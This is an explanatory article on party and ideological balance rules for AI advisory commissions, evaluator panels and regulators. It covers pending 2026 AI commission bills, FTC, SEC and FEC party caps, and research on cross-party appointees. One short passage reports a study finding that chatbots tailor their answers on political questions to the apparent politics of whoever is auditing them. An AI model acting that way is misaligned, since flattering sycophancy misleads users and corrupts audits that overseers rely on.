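# Requiring ideological balance on panels that advise on and evaluate AI

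## What it means to require balance on a panel

A balance requirement is a rule that a panel must include members from more than one political party or viewpoint. The U.S. Congress capped each party's share of the seats when it created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) requires the outside committees that advise federal agencies to be "fairly balanced". Governments and companies are now setting up panels to advise on artificial intelligence (AI) and to test AI models, and some people want both parties to share those seats too. In July 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, introduced the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026), a bill to create a 17-member commission on AI and other new technologies.

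The stakes in choosing members depend on what the panel can do. Some panels are regulators with the power to make decisions. The FTC can write rules with the force of law, judge cases in-house and sue companies in federal court, as the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It has five commissioners, so a single vote can decide a case.

FACA, now part of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), limits advisory committees to a function that is "advisory only" and leaves the decision to an official. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape for Improved Evidence-based Decision Making* reports that the government spent about $373 million on 960 committees in 2019. Because these committees can influence decisions only through their credibility, who sits on them can matter as much as what they recommend.

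Evaluators measure an AI model. They may be raters, who score its answers (for political slant, for example), or a red team, which attacks the model to find its faults. If the group leans one way, the measurement itself will contain an error that later readers will have trouble spotting.

### Four kinds of rule

A party cap limits how many members may belong to one party. Under the U.S. Code's section on the *Securities and Exchange Commission*, no more than three of the stock-market regulator's five commissioners may come from the same party, and presidents are supposed to alternate between parties as they fill seats. The cap doesn't require members from any other party, so a commission with three Republicans and two vacant seats complies with it.

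A split appointment rule applies to the people who choose the members, giving leaders of both parties a fixed number of seats to fill. Under the Cruz and Warnock bill, the president would appoint five members. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would each appoint four members, two of them on the recommendation of the minority leader in their chamber. The chairs of two congressional committees and their minority counterparts would share the last four appointments. The bill has no clause on the members' own politics, so a Democratic leader could pick a Republican or someone who has never joined a party.

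The best-known fair-balance clause is in FACA, which requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented on it and the functions it performs. The clause specifies no numbers and does not mention parties. Congress never defined "fairly balanced", as Moy (2005) pointed out in *Political and Professional Considerations in the Appointment of Federal Advisory Committee Members*, a paper for the US National Academies. Because Congress had explicitly required party balance in dozens of other statutes, Moy inferred that the phrase does not refer to party at all.

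Evaluators use a rater quota, which fixes the political mix of the people who score. Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news outlets for bias and reliability, has three analysts, one each from the left, right and center, score most items. The analysts then see each other's scores and try to settle their differences. If a large gap remains, a second balanced trio rates the item. AllSides, which does similar work, uses six reviewers from the left, center and right. Both companies rate journalism, but the procedure would work just as well on a chatbot's answers.

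In March 2016 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required agencies to choose their advisers without regard to party. By that October it had gone no further than a Senate committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2016).

### What balance is not

People often ask for balance when they want something else, most commonly expertise. The U.S. Senate bill covers the two in separate clauses, one dividing the appointments and the other restricting them to people with demonstrated expertise in fields such as ethics, law, medicine and technology. A panel can have either without the other. About a third of the 976 federal advisory committees in 2004 had no technical experts, according to *Fairly Balanced* (Brown 2008), a study of how Congress, courts and agencies have read the FACA clause.

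Balance is also different from freedom from conflicts of interest. A biologist who has argued for gene therapy all her life has a bias, while one who owns shares in a gene-therapy company has a conflict of interest. The National Academy of Sciences, as Brown describes its guidelines, defines conflicts narrowly and tolerates a good deal of bias, because it can offset one member's leaning with another's. Financial interests can't be offset this way, because two members with opposite stakes do not make a panel disinterested. Federal practice blurs the distinction, because agencies review members appointed as experts for conflicts but do not review "representatives", who speak for a group. Congress's audit office, the GAO, complained in 2004 that some agencies were appointing experts as representatives of their own fields, which exempted them from the review.

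Demographic and geographic representation is also a separate aim from ideological balance. Federal guidelines have directed agencies to consider the geographic, ethnic and social impact of a committee's advice when they choose its members. But a committee with members from every region and ethnic group may still agree on every political question it faces.

The last confusion, specific to AI, is between a balanced panel and a neutral model. The White House's 2025 demand for "ideologically neutral" AI from federal contractors concerns what a model writes, and a company could try to meet it without a panel. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used AI models instead of people as graders in a test of political slant, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. When people do the grading, a balanced panel is a way to measure the model's neutrality. *Political Neutrality as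 Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping the two sides' approval equal. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 disputed issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, the default answers of OpenAI's GPT model scored 0.72 with people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 with people on the conservative side, a gap that raters from one side alone could not have revealed.

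A chatbot's answers to political questions can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put the same policy questions to chatbot models several times, with the questioner posing as a progressive Democrat in one run and a conservative Republican in another. According to the paper, such audits partly record the model fitting its answers to the questioner's apparent politics.

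### Balance relative to what?

Every balance requirement needs a reference point, and most arguments about balance are about which one to use. Moy quotes at length from a 1989 case about a food-safety committee, in which Judge Silberman observed that someone must decide which views to balance before anyone can balance them. He wrote that the relevant views are "virtually infinite", and that sorting them into a few categories as if they were political parties is "quite artificial and arbitrary".

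A panel's balance is usually judged against the two parties, the public, qualified experts, or the interests that the decision affects. These standards can differ widely. Suppose a health department wants nine people to advise on whether hospitals may let an AI system sort emergency patients without a doctor checking each decision. Both parties are divided on the question. Among the public, 60 percent oppose the plan, 30 percent support it, and 10 percent are unsure. Of the researchers who have studied such systems, 80 percent think the plan is safe.

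| Balance relative to | The nine members | Their views at the start |
|---|---|---|
| The two parties | Four Democrats, four Republicans, one independent | Impossible to predict |
| The public | Five opponents, three supporters, one undecided | 5 to 3 against |
| Qualified experts | Seven researchers who think it safe, two who do not | 7 to 2 in favor |
| Affected interests | Two patients, two nurses, two emergency doctors, a hospital manager, an insurer, a developer | Depends on how many seats each group gets |

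Each of these panels is balanced, but two of them would start with majorities for opposite answers. The party-balanced panel might even be unanimous, because its rule doesn't cover members' views on the question.

People's opinions often don't follow their party, so party can be a poor stand-in for opinion. Stray and colleagues sorted participants by their position on each issue instead of by party, then checked how well the issues lined up with a single liberal-conservative axis. Views on labor unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to that axis, and individuals did not consistently take all the liberal or all the conservative positions. A quota of left, center and right raters would therefore miss part of the disagreement on such issues. Ad Fontes acknowledges in its *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* that critics find the left-right axis too narrow, but defends it as easy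 for a wide audience to use.

The other reference points also have problems. If a nine-seat panel had to match the public, a view held by 5 percent of people would get less than half a seat. Brown points out more generally that a committee small enough for serious discussion cannot represent the population's interests in proportion. Matching the experts leads to disputes over who counts as an expert, and the panel will share any blind spot that the whole field has. If the panel has to match affected interests, it is unclear who should speak for patients, because nearly everyone could become an emergency patient.

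Brown tries to get around this by changing what members represent. They may speak for direct interests (what a particular group wants), for abstract interests (clean air or workplace safety, which belong to nobody in particular), or for perspectives, by which he means the questions and knowledge that come from a shared experience or training. Having cancer or a degree in toxicology gives someone a perspective. He prefers perspectives because they leave a member free to change her mind. That seems right for a committee whose job is to deliberate, but it is less help to a legislator who needs a rule that others can check, because perspectives can't be counted the way Republicans can.

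### Why people want balance, and why others resist it

The case for balance begins with the limits of expertise. Moy argues that a government agency can almost never act on knowledge alone. It also has to use discretion, meaning choices about values and priorities, and expert panels often fail to notice or admit where knowledge ends and discretion begins. In his example, scientists want a high degree of statistical confidence before they accept that a chemical causes a disease, but an official with hundreds of lives at risk may reasonably act on less, and how much less is a question of policy. Similarly, a red team can count how often an AI model helps with dangerous requests, but deciding what rate is low enough for release requires a value judgment. If everyone on the panel has the same training and politics, that judgment can pass for a factual finding, whereas a member who disagrees will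 at least make it clear that the panel is making a choice.

Balance may also make it harder for the losing side to dismiss a panel's result as rigged, since people who share its views took part. The GAO held that advisory committees must not only be balanced but also "be perceived as being" balanced to be effective.

A third argument for balance is that if both parties helped to choose a panel, the winner of the next election has less reason to scrap it. But a balance rule does little to make a panel last if one side can remove the other's members. The FTC had a cap on members from one party, yet President Trump fired its two Democratic members in 2025, which left two Republicans, and the Supreme Court upheld the firings in June 2026. Agencies whose leaders lose their protection from being fired will be "more prone to change with each election cycle", according to the National Law Review's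 *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

Opponents worry first about expertise. Panels have few seats, and reserving one for a viewpoint shrinks the pool of people who can fill it. If only a few dozen people know how to test a model for some rare danger, and most of them vote the same way, a party quota will turn good testers away. Balance and expertise already conflict in the debate over the Cruz and Warnock bill. The ethicist Ravitsky told News From The States in August 2026 that bipartisanship on the bill's commission was key. The same article argued that the commission also needed AI developers, but the bill reserves no seats for them.

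Another objection is that requiring balance can create false balance, which means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence strongly favors one. In the hospital example, a panel with equal numbers for and against would make a field that splits 80 to 20 look evenly divided. This objection is strongest on questions of fact, so Stray and colleagues kept to disputes over values, asking about carbon taxes but not about whether the climate is changing. Even so, one participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers with the words "There are not two sides of this coin".

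The remaining objection is that requiring balance may create the partisanship it is supposed to limit, because someone who holds a seat as a Democrat has a reason to vote like one. Brown wants members to be open about their political views because it improves discussion, but still warns against turning committees into arenas for party politics.

Much of this disagreement can be tested against evidence, and it comes down to three questions. The first is whether balance makes people trust a panel more. This kind of trust is called perceived legitimacy, which means how far people accept a body's right to decide or advise, including when they dislike the result. That last condition matters because praise from people who agree with a panel shows only that they like its conclusion.

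Accuracy here means how close a panel's answers come to the truth on questions where the truth can be checked, such as whether a forecast was correct or whether a model gives out a dangerous recipe. A panel's value choices cannot be checked this way, so evidence about whether balance makes a panel less accurate cannot settle who should make those choices.

Requiring balance may also lead to strategic positioning, in which people choose a party label, a nominee or a stated opinion for its effect on the outcome rather than sincerely. A president who must give a seat to the other party can look for the member of that party who agrees with him most. An expert who expects an opponent on the panel can overstate her view, hoping the compromise will match what she actually wanted.

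## Splitting appointments between the parties on AI commissions

Under a split appointment rule, a commission's party balance depends on who holds which office when the appointments fall due. One can estimate it by identifying who chooses each member, since one leader sometimes signs the appointment and another supplies the name, and then assuming that everyone picks from their own party. The assumption is crude, because the rule doesn't require it, but it shows how many seats a minority party can count on if no one from another party appoints its members.

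### The Cruz and Warnock commission

Cruz and Warnock introduced their U.S. Senate bill, S. 5130, on July 23, 2026. It would create a United States Commission on Human Dignity, with a budget of $2 million a year, to advise on the ethics of AI, robotics, biotechnology and similar fields. The president would fill five of the 17 seats. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker would each appoint four members, half of them recommended by the minority leader of that chamber, so each party would effectively choose two members per chamber. The chairs of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee would split the last four seats equally with the ranking members, who lead the minority party on each committee.

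Within Congress, every seat for the majority comes with a seat for the minority. The twelve congressional seats therefore divide six to six whether one party controls both chambers or each party controls one. The president's five seats have no counterpart on the other side:

- President's party: 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11
- Other party: 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 6

The larger group could lose two of its eleven votes and still have nine, a majority of the commission, while the smaller group would have to win over three people to reach a majority.

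Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, raised this problem in States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026). He saw "an attempt for bipartisan nomination" in the bill, but thought the commission could still end up "fairly partisan" because one party controlled all three branches of government. The seat count supports his worry but not his explanation. The tilt comes entirely from the presidency, since the president's party would still have eleven seats if the other party ran Congress.

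It would also last, because members would serve five-year terms and could lose their seats early only for cause. The commission would close on October 1, 2032. If Congress passed the bill at the start of 2027, appointments would be due by the middle of that year, and the terms would run out in mid-2032, a few months before the commission closed. A president who took office in January 2029 would inherit the previous president's five appointees and could fill only vacant seats. A new president from the other party would have little reason to listen to the commission, because opponents would have chosen eleven of its members.

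Eleven votes would give the president's party control of the commission's leadership and, most likely, of the wording of its reports. The commission would not necessarily vote on party lines, though, because AI does not yet divide Republicans neatly from Democrats. Each of the commission bills described here has sponsors from both parties. The commission could also only advise, since the bill bars it from issuing regulations or compelling anyone to act.

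### The Warner and Rounds commission

The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (S. 4046), also called the Warner-Rounds bill, would create a different AI commission. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced it on March 11, 2026. MeriTalk reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced the House companion, H.R. 8345, in April. The commission would have 13 months to recommend laws on worker retraining, unemployment insurance, education and taxes as AI changes the economy.

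The president appoints none of its ten voting members, and the administration's only members are four nonvoting deputy secretaries, from the departments of Education, Labor, Commerce and the Treasury. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House appoint three voting members each, and the two minority leaders appoint two each. A party that controls both chambers therefore gets six voting seats and the other party gets four. If each party controls one chamber, each gets five. Under the Cruz and Warnock bill, by contrast, control of Congress does not affect the partisan split.

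The majority party's advantage comes entirely from the expert seats. Each of the four leaders must appoint one sitting member of Congress and fill any remaining seats with outsiders known for their work on AI, education, retraining or taxation, so the politicians always split two to two. When one party controls both chambers, its leaders choose four of the six experts. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* reported that all ten commissioners would be members of Congress, but the bill's text allows only four, and the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Economy of the Future Commission Act Section-by-Section* confirms that each leader picks "one (and only one)" sitting member.

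So a rule that appears to share political power also determines who supplies the expertise. For example, the bill requires the commission to estimate how many jobs AI will eliminate over the next ten years. Economists disagree about such forecasts, and under one-party control the majority's leaders could choose twice as many of the people making them.

### An even split, from 2023

Congress had considered a commission split equally between the parties before. In June 2023, Representatives Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the *National AI Commission Act* (2023) in the House. The commission would have had 20 members, ten appointed by each party, and would have recommended a binding system of AI regulation.

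Including the president without upsetting the party balance required extra rules. The four party leaders in Congress would each have appointed three members, giving each party six. The president would have appointed eight more, four of them freely. For the other four, the opposing party's leader in each chamber would have sent the president a list of five people, and the president would have chosen two from each list. This would have added four members to each side, for a 10 to 10 split whichever party controlled Congress.

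A president could still choose the most agreeable names on each list. The leaders who wrote the lists could respond by leaving off anyone they thought too agreeable, so both sides would have a reason to study how candidates are likely to vote. Even so, requiring two of the president's five appointees to come from opposition lists would narrow the split under the Cruz and Warnock bill from 11–6 to 9–8. The president would lose little, because trusted advisers could still serve elsewhere, such as on PCAST, the White House's science council.

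The table gives the count for each bill on the assumption that everyone appoints their own side. The president's party comes first.

| Bill | President's party controls Congress | Each party controls one chamber | Other party controls Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Warnock, 2026 (17 seats) | 11 to 6 | 11 to 6 | 11 to 6 |
| Warner and Rounds, 2026 (10 voting seats) | 6 to 4 | 5 to 5 | 4 to 6 |
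| National AI Commission Act, 2023 (20 seats) | 10 to 10 | 10 to 10 | 10 to 10 |

The 2023 bill attracted six Democratic and five Republican sponsors, but LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) records no action after its referral to the House Science Committee. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Warner and Rounds bill was still at its first stage in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 4046 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), and its companion was pending in five House committees. The Cruz and Warnock bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. The 2026 bills will lapse too unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

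### What the seat counts leave open

None of the three bills requires a test of nominees' views, and none has a party cap like the FTC's. The sponsors of the Cruz and Warnock U.S. Senate bill promise "members across the political spectrum" in their summary, but the bill's text calls only for expertise and integrity. The Warner and Rounds bill sets a party requirement only for the co-chairs, one of whom must be a Democrat and the other a Republican.

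The Cruz and Warnock bill takes a position in its instructions to the commission. Members must defend the dignity of every person, whom the bill describes as having a body and "a rational and moral nature", and must encourage humility about "technological mastery over human nature". Many people in both parties would accept this, but some philosophers and technologists would not, such as those who think that a mind without a body could have the same dignity. Dividing the seats between the parties does not help them, because the mandate already rules out their view.

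Under the Cruz and Warnock bill, the majority leaders formally appoint the people whom the minority leaders recommend. The bill has no provision for a majority leader refusing a name, and an unfilled seat stays vacant until someone fills it through the same process. If the president's party controlled both chambers and its leaders left the four seats for the minority leaders' picks empty, the commission would start with eleven members from one side and two from the other. The Warner and Rounds bill and the 2023 bill avoid this by letting minority leaders appoint people directly.

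A quorum, the number of members who must be present, can protect a minority if the majority cannot reach it alone. The Cruz and Warnock bill sets the quorum at nine, so the eleven members from the president's party could meet and act without anyone from the other party present.

The Warner and Rounds bill sets the quorum at seven, which seems to force a majority of six to bring in at least one appointee of the other party. But the bill counts the four deputy secretaries as nonvoting members and does not specify whether they count toward the seven. If they do, the majority's six appointees and one deputy secretary are enough. Vacancies weaken the protection further. After the 45-day deadline for appointments, a vacancy changes the quorum to a majority of the members then serving. If nine of the ten voting seats were filled and only voting members counted, the quorum would be five. A minority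 leader who withheld an appointment in protest could therefore make it easier for the majority to act alone. Warner's office took these rules from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a cyber defense body that Congress created in 2018.

Members of the Cruz and Warnock commission would elect a chairman and vice chairman by majority vote, so eleven members voting together could win both posts. The chairman would then appoint the executive director and staff, after consulting the members and with the approval of the two congressional committees.

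The Warner and Rounds bill gives the minority much more power through the co-chairs. They must come from different parties and different chambers, and all four congressional leaders must agree on them. The co-chairs call the meetings, sign the subpoenas and hire the staff. The bill's wording suggests that they must act together, in which case either party can block any of these actions. For a party with four of the ten votes, that veto is probably worth more than a fifth vote. However, the commission could fail if the leaders cannot agree on the co-chairs, because the bill has no fallback. The 2023 bill would have let the members elect the co-chairs, one from each party's appointees.

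A member of the Cruz and Warnock commission who lost a vote could add a dissenting view to the annual report. The bill does not extend that right to the "targeted reports" and advisory opinions that the commission could issue between annual reports. The other two bills have no dissent clause, though members of their commissions could presumably agree to print dissents.

This matters most for the Warner and Rounds commission, which must produce "consensus legislative recommendations". The bill does not define consensus, and it lets the commission act by a majority of the members present and voting, so four members could carry a recommendation at a meeting where seven vote. Without published votes or dissents, Congress could not tell a recommendation that passed 6 to 4 along party lines from one that every member supported. A bipartisan commission is useful mainly because it can show which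 recommendations have support from both parties, since party leaders in Congress can already produce one-sided recommendations on their own.

House Democrats set up their own commission on AI and the economy in December 2025. Democrats from an earlier bipartisan task force were to hold "key roles", according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025), and the agenda included policy areas that were not priorities for Republicans. A commission that needs votes from both parties may have to drop such topics, which a one-party group is free to choose.

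### Balance without party seats

A private group can also try to balance itself without waiting for Congress. On June 11, 2026, two think tanks, the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the left-leaning Urban Institute, launched a joint commission on AI and work. Three months later they named its 20 commissioners, listed in City Colleges of Chicago's *AEI-Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026). The commission plans to publish policy proposals as it goes and a final report in 2027.

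The commission's balance comes from pairing its leaders. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, shares the chair with Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House, and each think tank supplies one of the two directors. The other members include the head of the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, and the president of the Communications Workers of America, a union. Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*, the project's website, promises a "cross-ideological body", but the founders have not published any rule on how many members should come from each side. The announcement gives a party label for only one of the 20 commissioners, the former Democratic congressman Tim Ryan.

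Outsiders therefore can't check the commission's balance by counting each party's appointees, as they can when a bill sets the split. The safeguard is each host's concern for its reputation. If AEI or the Urban Institute thought the report lopsided, it could presumably refuse to endorse it, and a report endorsed by only one of them would lose much of its appeal. That arguably protects both sides better than a 6 to 4 vote does, but it works only because the two institutions chose to cooperate, and legislators can't count on that. The commission also invites corporate donations, and pairing a Democrat with a Republican doesn't address conflicts of interest that both might share.

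In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026), a former adviser to Raimondo at the Commerce Department, calls for Congress to create a "bipartisan public-private" commission that would report within six months. Its members would include former officials, independent experts, public-interest groups, companies (including AI developers), and leaders of the congressional committees for technology, commerce and national security. She does not say how many seats each party would get or who would appoint the members.

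Baird's list answers a complaint about the Cruz and Warnock bill, which reserves no place for people who build AI. But the list leaves lawmakers to define "bipartisan", and the three congressional bills differ most on that point. One of her precedents, the commission on the September 11 attacks, had five Republicans and five Democrats. Her other example supports starting with a private group. The Markle Foundation, which she used to run, convened a task force on national security and information before Congress created the September 11 commission. She says agencies began adopting the task force's recommendations while the official commission was still at work.

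International panels can't divide their seats between two parties, so they use other categories. The European Union's AI Act sets up a scientific panel to help enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission selects its members for their expertise and independence from AI companies. It must also ensure fair representation by gender and geography, but the law has no criteria for members' politics.

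The United Nations has gone further with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses research on the technology's opportunities and risks. More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates based on expertise, discipline, gender and geography, and the General Assembly appointed them all in February 2026. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, and no country can have more than two members. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose any potential conflicts of interest.

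Geographic balance at the UN serves part of the purpose that party balance serves in Washington, because many arguments about AI at the UN are between richer and poorer countries. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, much as the Warner and Rounds bill requires a Democrat and a Republican. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

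The UN General Assembly approved the appointments to its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States had two members on the panel, the most the rules allow, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the US representative objected to the panel as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". More seats would not have resolved this objection, because the dispute was over whether the UN should have such a panel at all.

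Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions, including a large state-owned bank. A geographic rule provides for a Russian expert but does not establish whether that expert is independent of the Russian government. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreements.

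## Party caps on regulatory commissions

Split appointments work for advisory commissions, but Congress can't use them for a regulator. The members of a body that writes binding rules or sues companies are officers of the United States, and the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to nominate senior officers and the Senate to confirm them. Congress once let its own leaders fill four seats on the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance laws, but the Supreme Court struck that arrangement down in 1976. Since then Congress has only been able to narrow the president's choice of regulators, which it often does with a party cap.

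*Partisan Balance with Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) traces federal caps back to at least 1882, when Congress set up a five-member commission to keep polygamists from voting in Utah and allowed each party no more than three seats. More than half of the federal agencies led by multiple members now have a cap. Most have an odd number of seats and limit each party to a bare majority. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, has five seats and a limit of three, as do the SEC and the FTC. The FEC also has a limit of three but has six seats, so neither party can have a majority.

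### Who counts as a party member

The laws limit how many commissioners may be "members of the same political party", but they generally don't define membership. In 2004 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that party registration determines membership. It also concluded that compliance depends on the other members' affiliations when the president appoints a new commissioner. A commissioner who changes party after joining therefore doesn't violate the limit, and her switch can open a seat for another member of her old party.

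Independents don't count toward either party's limit. A Republican president could give the five seats on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination, to three Republicans and two independents, or two Libertarians. Presidents have rarely tried this. Among 216 cross-party appointments between 1979 and 2014, Feinstein and Hemel found only seven independents, and most of those leaned toward the party opposing the president. Democratic presidents chose three who had worked for Republican senators.

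Nobody really enforces the caps. Feinstein and Hemel knew of no lawsuit asking a court to overturn a commission's decision because one party had too many seats. They also found no president who had openly exceeded a cap, which isn't surprising since the caps are easy to satisfy on paper.

### Do caps change who gets appointed?

A 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that appointees from the other party typically supported the president who chose them, and that presidents of both parties had avoided choosing "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other party.

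Feinstein and Hemel, both law scholars, tested that claim on appointments to 23 agencies from 1979 to 2014, under six presidents. Twenty-two of them had a cap in law, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions, followed one by custom.

Feinstein and Hemel inferred each appointee's politics from campaign donations. They used scores from the political scientist Adam Bonica, who built a database of more than 130 million contributions and an algorithm that places people who give to similar candidates close together on a scale. The scale runs from −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For members of Congress, these scores correlate at 0.92 with scores based on their votes. Feinstein and Hemel found scores for 578 of the 722 appointees, or 80 percent. Of these, 362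 belonged to the president's party and 216 were cross-party appointees.

They then compared the two groups under each president. If presidents were giving the other party's seats to members of that party who shared the president's views, the two averages would be close.

| President | Average score, own party | Average score, cross-party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (1979–80 only) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
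| Reagan | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Clinton | −0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| George W. Bush | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| Obama (to 2014) | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The gap more than doubled. The Democrats Reagan appointed were, on average, exactly in the middle of the scale, while the Republicans Obama appointed were about as conservative as those George W. Bush appointed. The Carter figure is uncertain because it comes from only 20 people, but the gap kept growing under presidents of both parties.

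The caps do seem to be responsible for the ideological split on commissions. Feinstein and Hemel compared commissioners with other senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries and their deputies, whose jobs had no cap. Under Reagan and George H. W. Bush, the views of both groups were similarly spread and clustered near the president's, so the caps had very little effect. By Obama's time, the capped commissions had a liberal cluster and a conservative one almost as large, while the other officials still had a single cluster near the president. If Obama had just liked appointing Republicans, he would have appointed them to the other jobs too.

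Their explanation is what political scientists call partisan sort, meaning that party has become a much better guide to ideology. In the 1970s there were many conservative Democrats, especially in the South, and a fair number of liberal Republicans, so a president with a seat to give the other party could choose among many like-minded people. As those people retired or changed parties, a president who also wanted someone competent in, say, telecommunications law often had to accept an ideological opponent.

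The evidence doesn't support a rival explanation, that senators from the other party force presidents to pick real opponents. If they did, the gap between presidents and their cross-party appointees should be widest when the opposition is strong in the Senate, but it was, if anything, slightly narrower when the opposition held more seats. In November 2013 Senate Democrats ended the minority's power to block most nominees with a filibuster, yet the Republicans Obama appointed over the next year were slightly more conservative than those he appointed the year before. Senators still have some influence, since the opposition's leader commonly suggests names for these seats and the White House accepts them or makes a counteroffer.

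A weakness of the donation scores is that they can change even when a donor's opinions don't. A lawyer who wants a seat on a commission might give to her party's candidates just to show loyalty, and her score would then become more extreme as the candidates did. Feinstein and Hemel answer that moderate candidates were still available to donors who preferred them, and that 11 of the 33 FCC appointees in their data gave money to both parties. Donations made to show loyalty are therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, though they may explain some of it.

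Evidence from commissioners' votes is more reassuring. Daniel Ho's 2007 study of the FCC, which Feinstein and Hemel describe, found that most cross-party appointees were genuine partisans. By his estimates, the most conservative commissioner was a Republican appointed by Clinton, and the three most liberal were Democrats appointed by Republican presidents. But FCC commissioners disagree unusually often. Ho counted 172 dissents and concurrences per commissioner there, against 12 at the FTC and six at the SEC, so votes are weaker evidence about other agencies.

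Party caps now produce commissions with a real mix of political views. Feinstein and Hemel say their data cannot show whether those commissions make better decisions. They suggest checking whether courts overturn mixed commissions' decisions less often, or whether inspectors general criticize the commissions less, but they did not run those tests.

The most plausible benefit is that minority commissioners can alert Congress to problems. Congress can't read every decision an agency makes, but it can pay attention when a commissioner dissents. This works only if the majority shares information with minority commissioners and they are willing to speak up. They may feel some loyalty to the president who appointed them, even one from the other party. Researchers have found that Supreme Court justices side with the government more often while the president who appointed them is still in office.

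### How presidents get around a cap

The oldest way around a party cap is to appoint a friendly member of the other party. President Nixon gave a Democratic seat on the FCC to James Quello, who had donated $1,100 to Nixon's reelection campaign. President Eisenhower gave a Democratic seat on the FTC to William Kern, whose main credential as a Democrat, according to the 1976 Senate report, was that his father had run for vice president in 1908. Partisan sorting has made such people harder to find, but only on the issues that divide the parties.

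Members can also change their registration. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, which studies discrimination but cannot issue binding rules, has eight members, no more than four of whom may belong to the same party. The president appoints four, and congressional leaders choose the rest. In 2003 and 2004, two Republican members re-registered as independents. President George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans, so six of the eight members were Republicans or had been until recently. The government treated the appointments as legal on the basis of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on party registration, which dates from this episode.

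Feinstein and Hemel left this commission out of their sample because it doesn't regulate anyone. They also found that it was the only agency where presidents had repeatedly tried to fill the other party's seats with sympathetic independents. This makes their results harder to use for predicting how a cap would affect an AI commission, because a commission that only studies and advises would resemble the agency where the cap worked worst.

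A president can also fill his own party's seats quickly and leave the others empty. In July 2026 the SEC had three Republicans and no Democrats, according to the law firm Cooley's commentary *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies*. The usual 3–2 split is only a custom. When one of the three Republicans leaves, the president can appoint another.

The Senate can also cause vacancies by refusing to confirm nominees. Delay does the most damage at the NLRB because its members must leave when their terms end, while SEC and FCC commissioners can stay on for a while. Feinstein and Hemel had donation scores for only six cross-party appointees to the NLRB after 2000. They suspected that some of the partisan fighting happened before confirmation, and the scores don't cover nominees who never took office.

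### Deadlock at the Federal Election Commission

A party cap that prevents either party from having a majority can cause deadlock, as at the Federal Election Commission. The commission needs four votes to open an investigation, find a violation or issue a rule. When all six seats are full and the commissioners split 3–3 along party lines, the commission can't take any of these actions.

Such splits used to be rare. Ann Ravel, a Democrat who had chaired the FEC, reported in *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (2017) that commissioners split on about 3 percent of the substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006 and about 30 percent in cases closed in 2016. Ravel wanted tougher enforcement and published the figures as she was leaving, so she was not a neutral observer. Commissioners will also disagree more often, even if they are no more partisan, if the law becomes less settled or complainants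 bring more ambitious cases. Still, a tenfold rise fits well with the sorting that Feinstein and Hemel found in appointments over roughly the same period.

Defenders of the FEC reply that it was designed to deadlock. Congress created the commission after the Watergate scandal, and a party that controlled it could use its investigations against opposing candidates. Because no party may hold more than three seats and enforcement requires four votes, a party cannot punish its opponents without persuading someone outside the party. On this view, a 3–3 vote means the case was too partisan to pursue.

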